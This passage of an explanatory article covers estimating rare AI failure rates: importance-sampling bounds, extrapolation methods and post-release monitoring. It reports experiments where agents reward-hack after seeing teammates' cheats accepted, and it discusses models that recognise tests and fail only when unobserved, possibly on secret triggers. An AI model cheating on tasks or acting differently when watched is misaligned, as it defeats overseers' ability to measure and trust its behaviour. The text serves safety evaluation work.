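The failure rate can also change when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on solitary agents would be a poor basis for forecasting failures in such a network, and failures that spread between agents also violate the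 assumption that failures are independent.

### The testing limit and systems that recognize tests

Importance sampling can improve on the 3/n bound only if engineers know something about where failures occur. After n draws from Q without a failure, the earlier bound for tests that don't resemble use still applies. That bound is 3W/n, where W is the largest weight of any input. Provided Q covers everything that can occur in use, the weights average 1 over draws from Q, so W is at least 1 and the bound can't be lower than 3/n.

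In the driving example, W is about 2. If all 10,000 simulated trips had been crash-free, the bound on the overall crash rate would have been 6 in 10,000, twice the bound from an ordinary test. The bound on crashes in fog would have been 6 in 100 million. The extra precision applies only to the danger the engineers oversampled. Claiming it for the whole system requires a separate reason to believe that the car is safe on other trips.

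The extrapolation methods rely on different assumptions, such as that activations are independent or that the tail has a particular shape. Researchers can test these assumptions on events common enough to count, as Wu and Hilton did with billions of samples. But an assumption that gives accurate estimates of one-in-a-billion probabilities for a small model may not hold for a larger model or a more complicated failure.

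Failure rates are harder to estimate for a system that fails only when nobody is testing it. Its earlier versions may never have shown the failure, so Uesato and colleagues' predictor may have nothing to learn from. Elicitation probabilities measured on recognizable tests could all be close to zero, and extending a line through them would predict a safe deployment. Steering the model toward harmful answers wouldn't fix this, because the weights would correctly convert the result back into the model's failure rate on the test.

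Wu and Hilton suggest an approach that might work in principle. Developers would define a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate the chance of catastrophe under it. They would have to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident, and any estimate above zero would then be a warning.

The probabilities involved are far too small for current methods to estimate. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a uniform distribution over messages of 100 tokens gives each message a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. A trigger that covers many messages would be more likely, but could still be much rarer than the one-in-a-billion events in their experiments. Importance sampling would also have to find the trigger, which may be impossible if it depends on a secret or a future event.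 Activation extrapolation wouldn't have to find it, but nobody has shown that it can detect a mechanism like this in a trained model.

Developers can avoid some of the problem by measuring elicitation probabilities on real queries after release, a form of monitoring that Jones and colleagues propose. If developers rerun a user's exact query, the model receives the same input as before, so nothing in the input reveals the test. A rise in the highest measured probability could warn developers before the first harmful answer. This is harder for agents that act over many steps, because developers would also have to reproduce the websites, files and people the agent deals with, and any difference could reveal the test.
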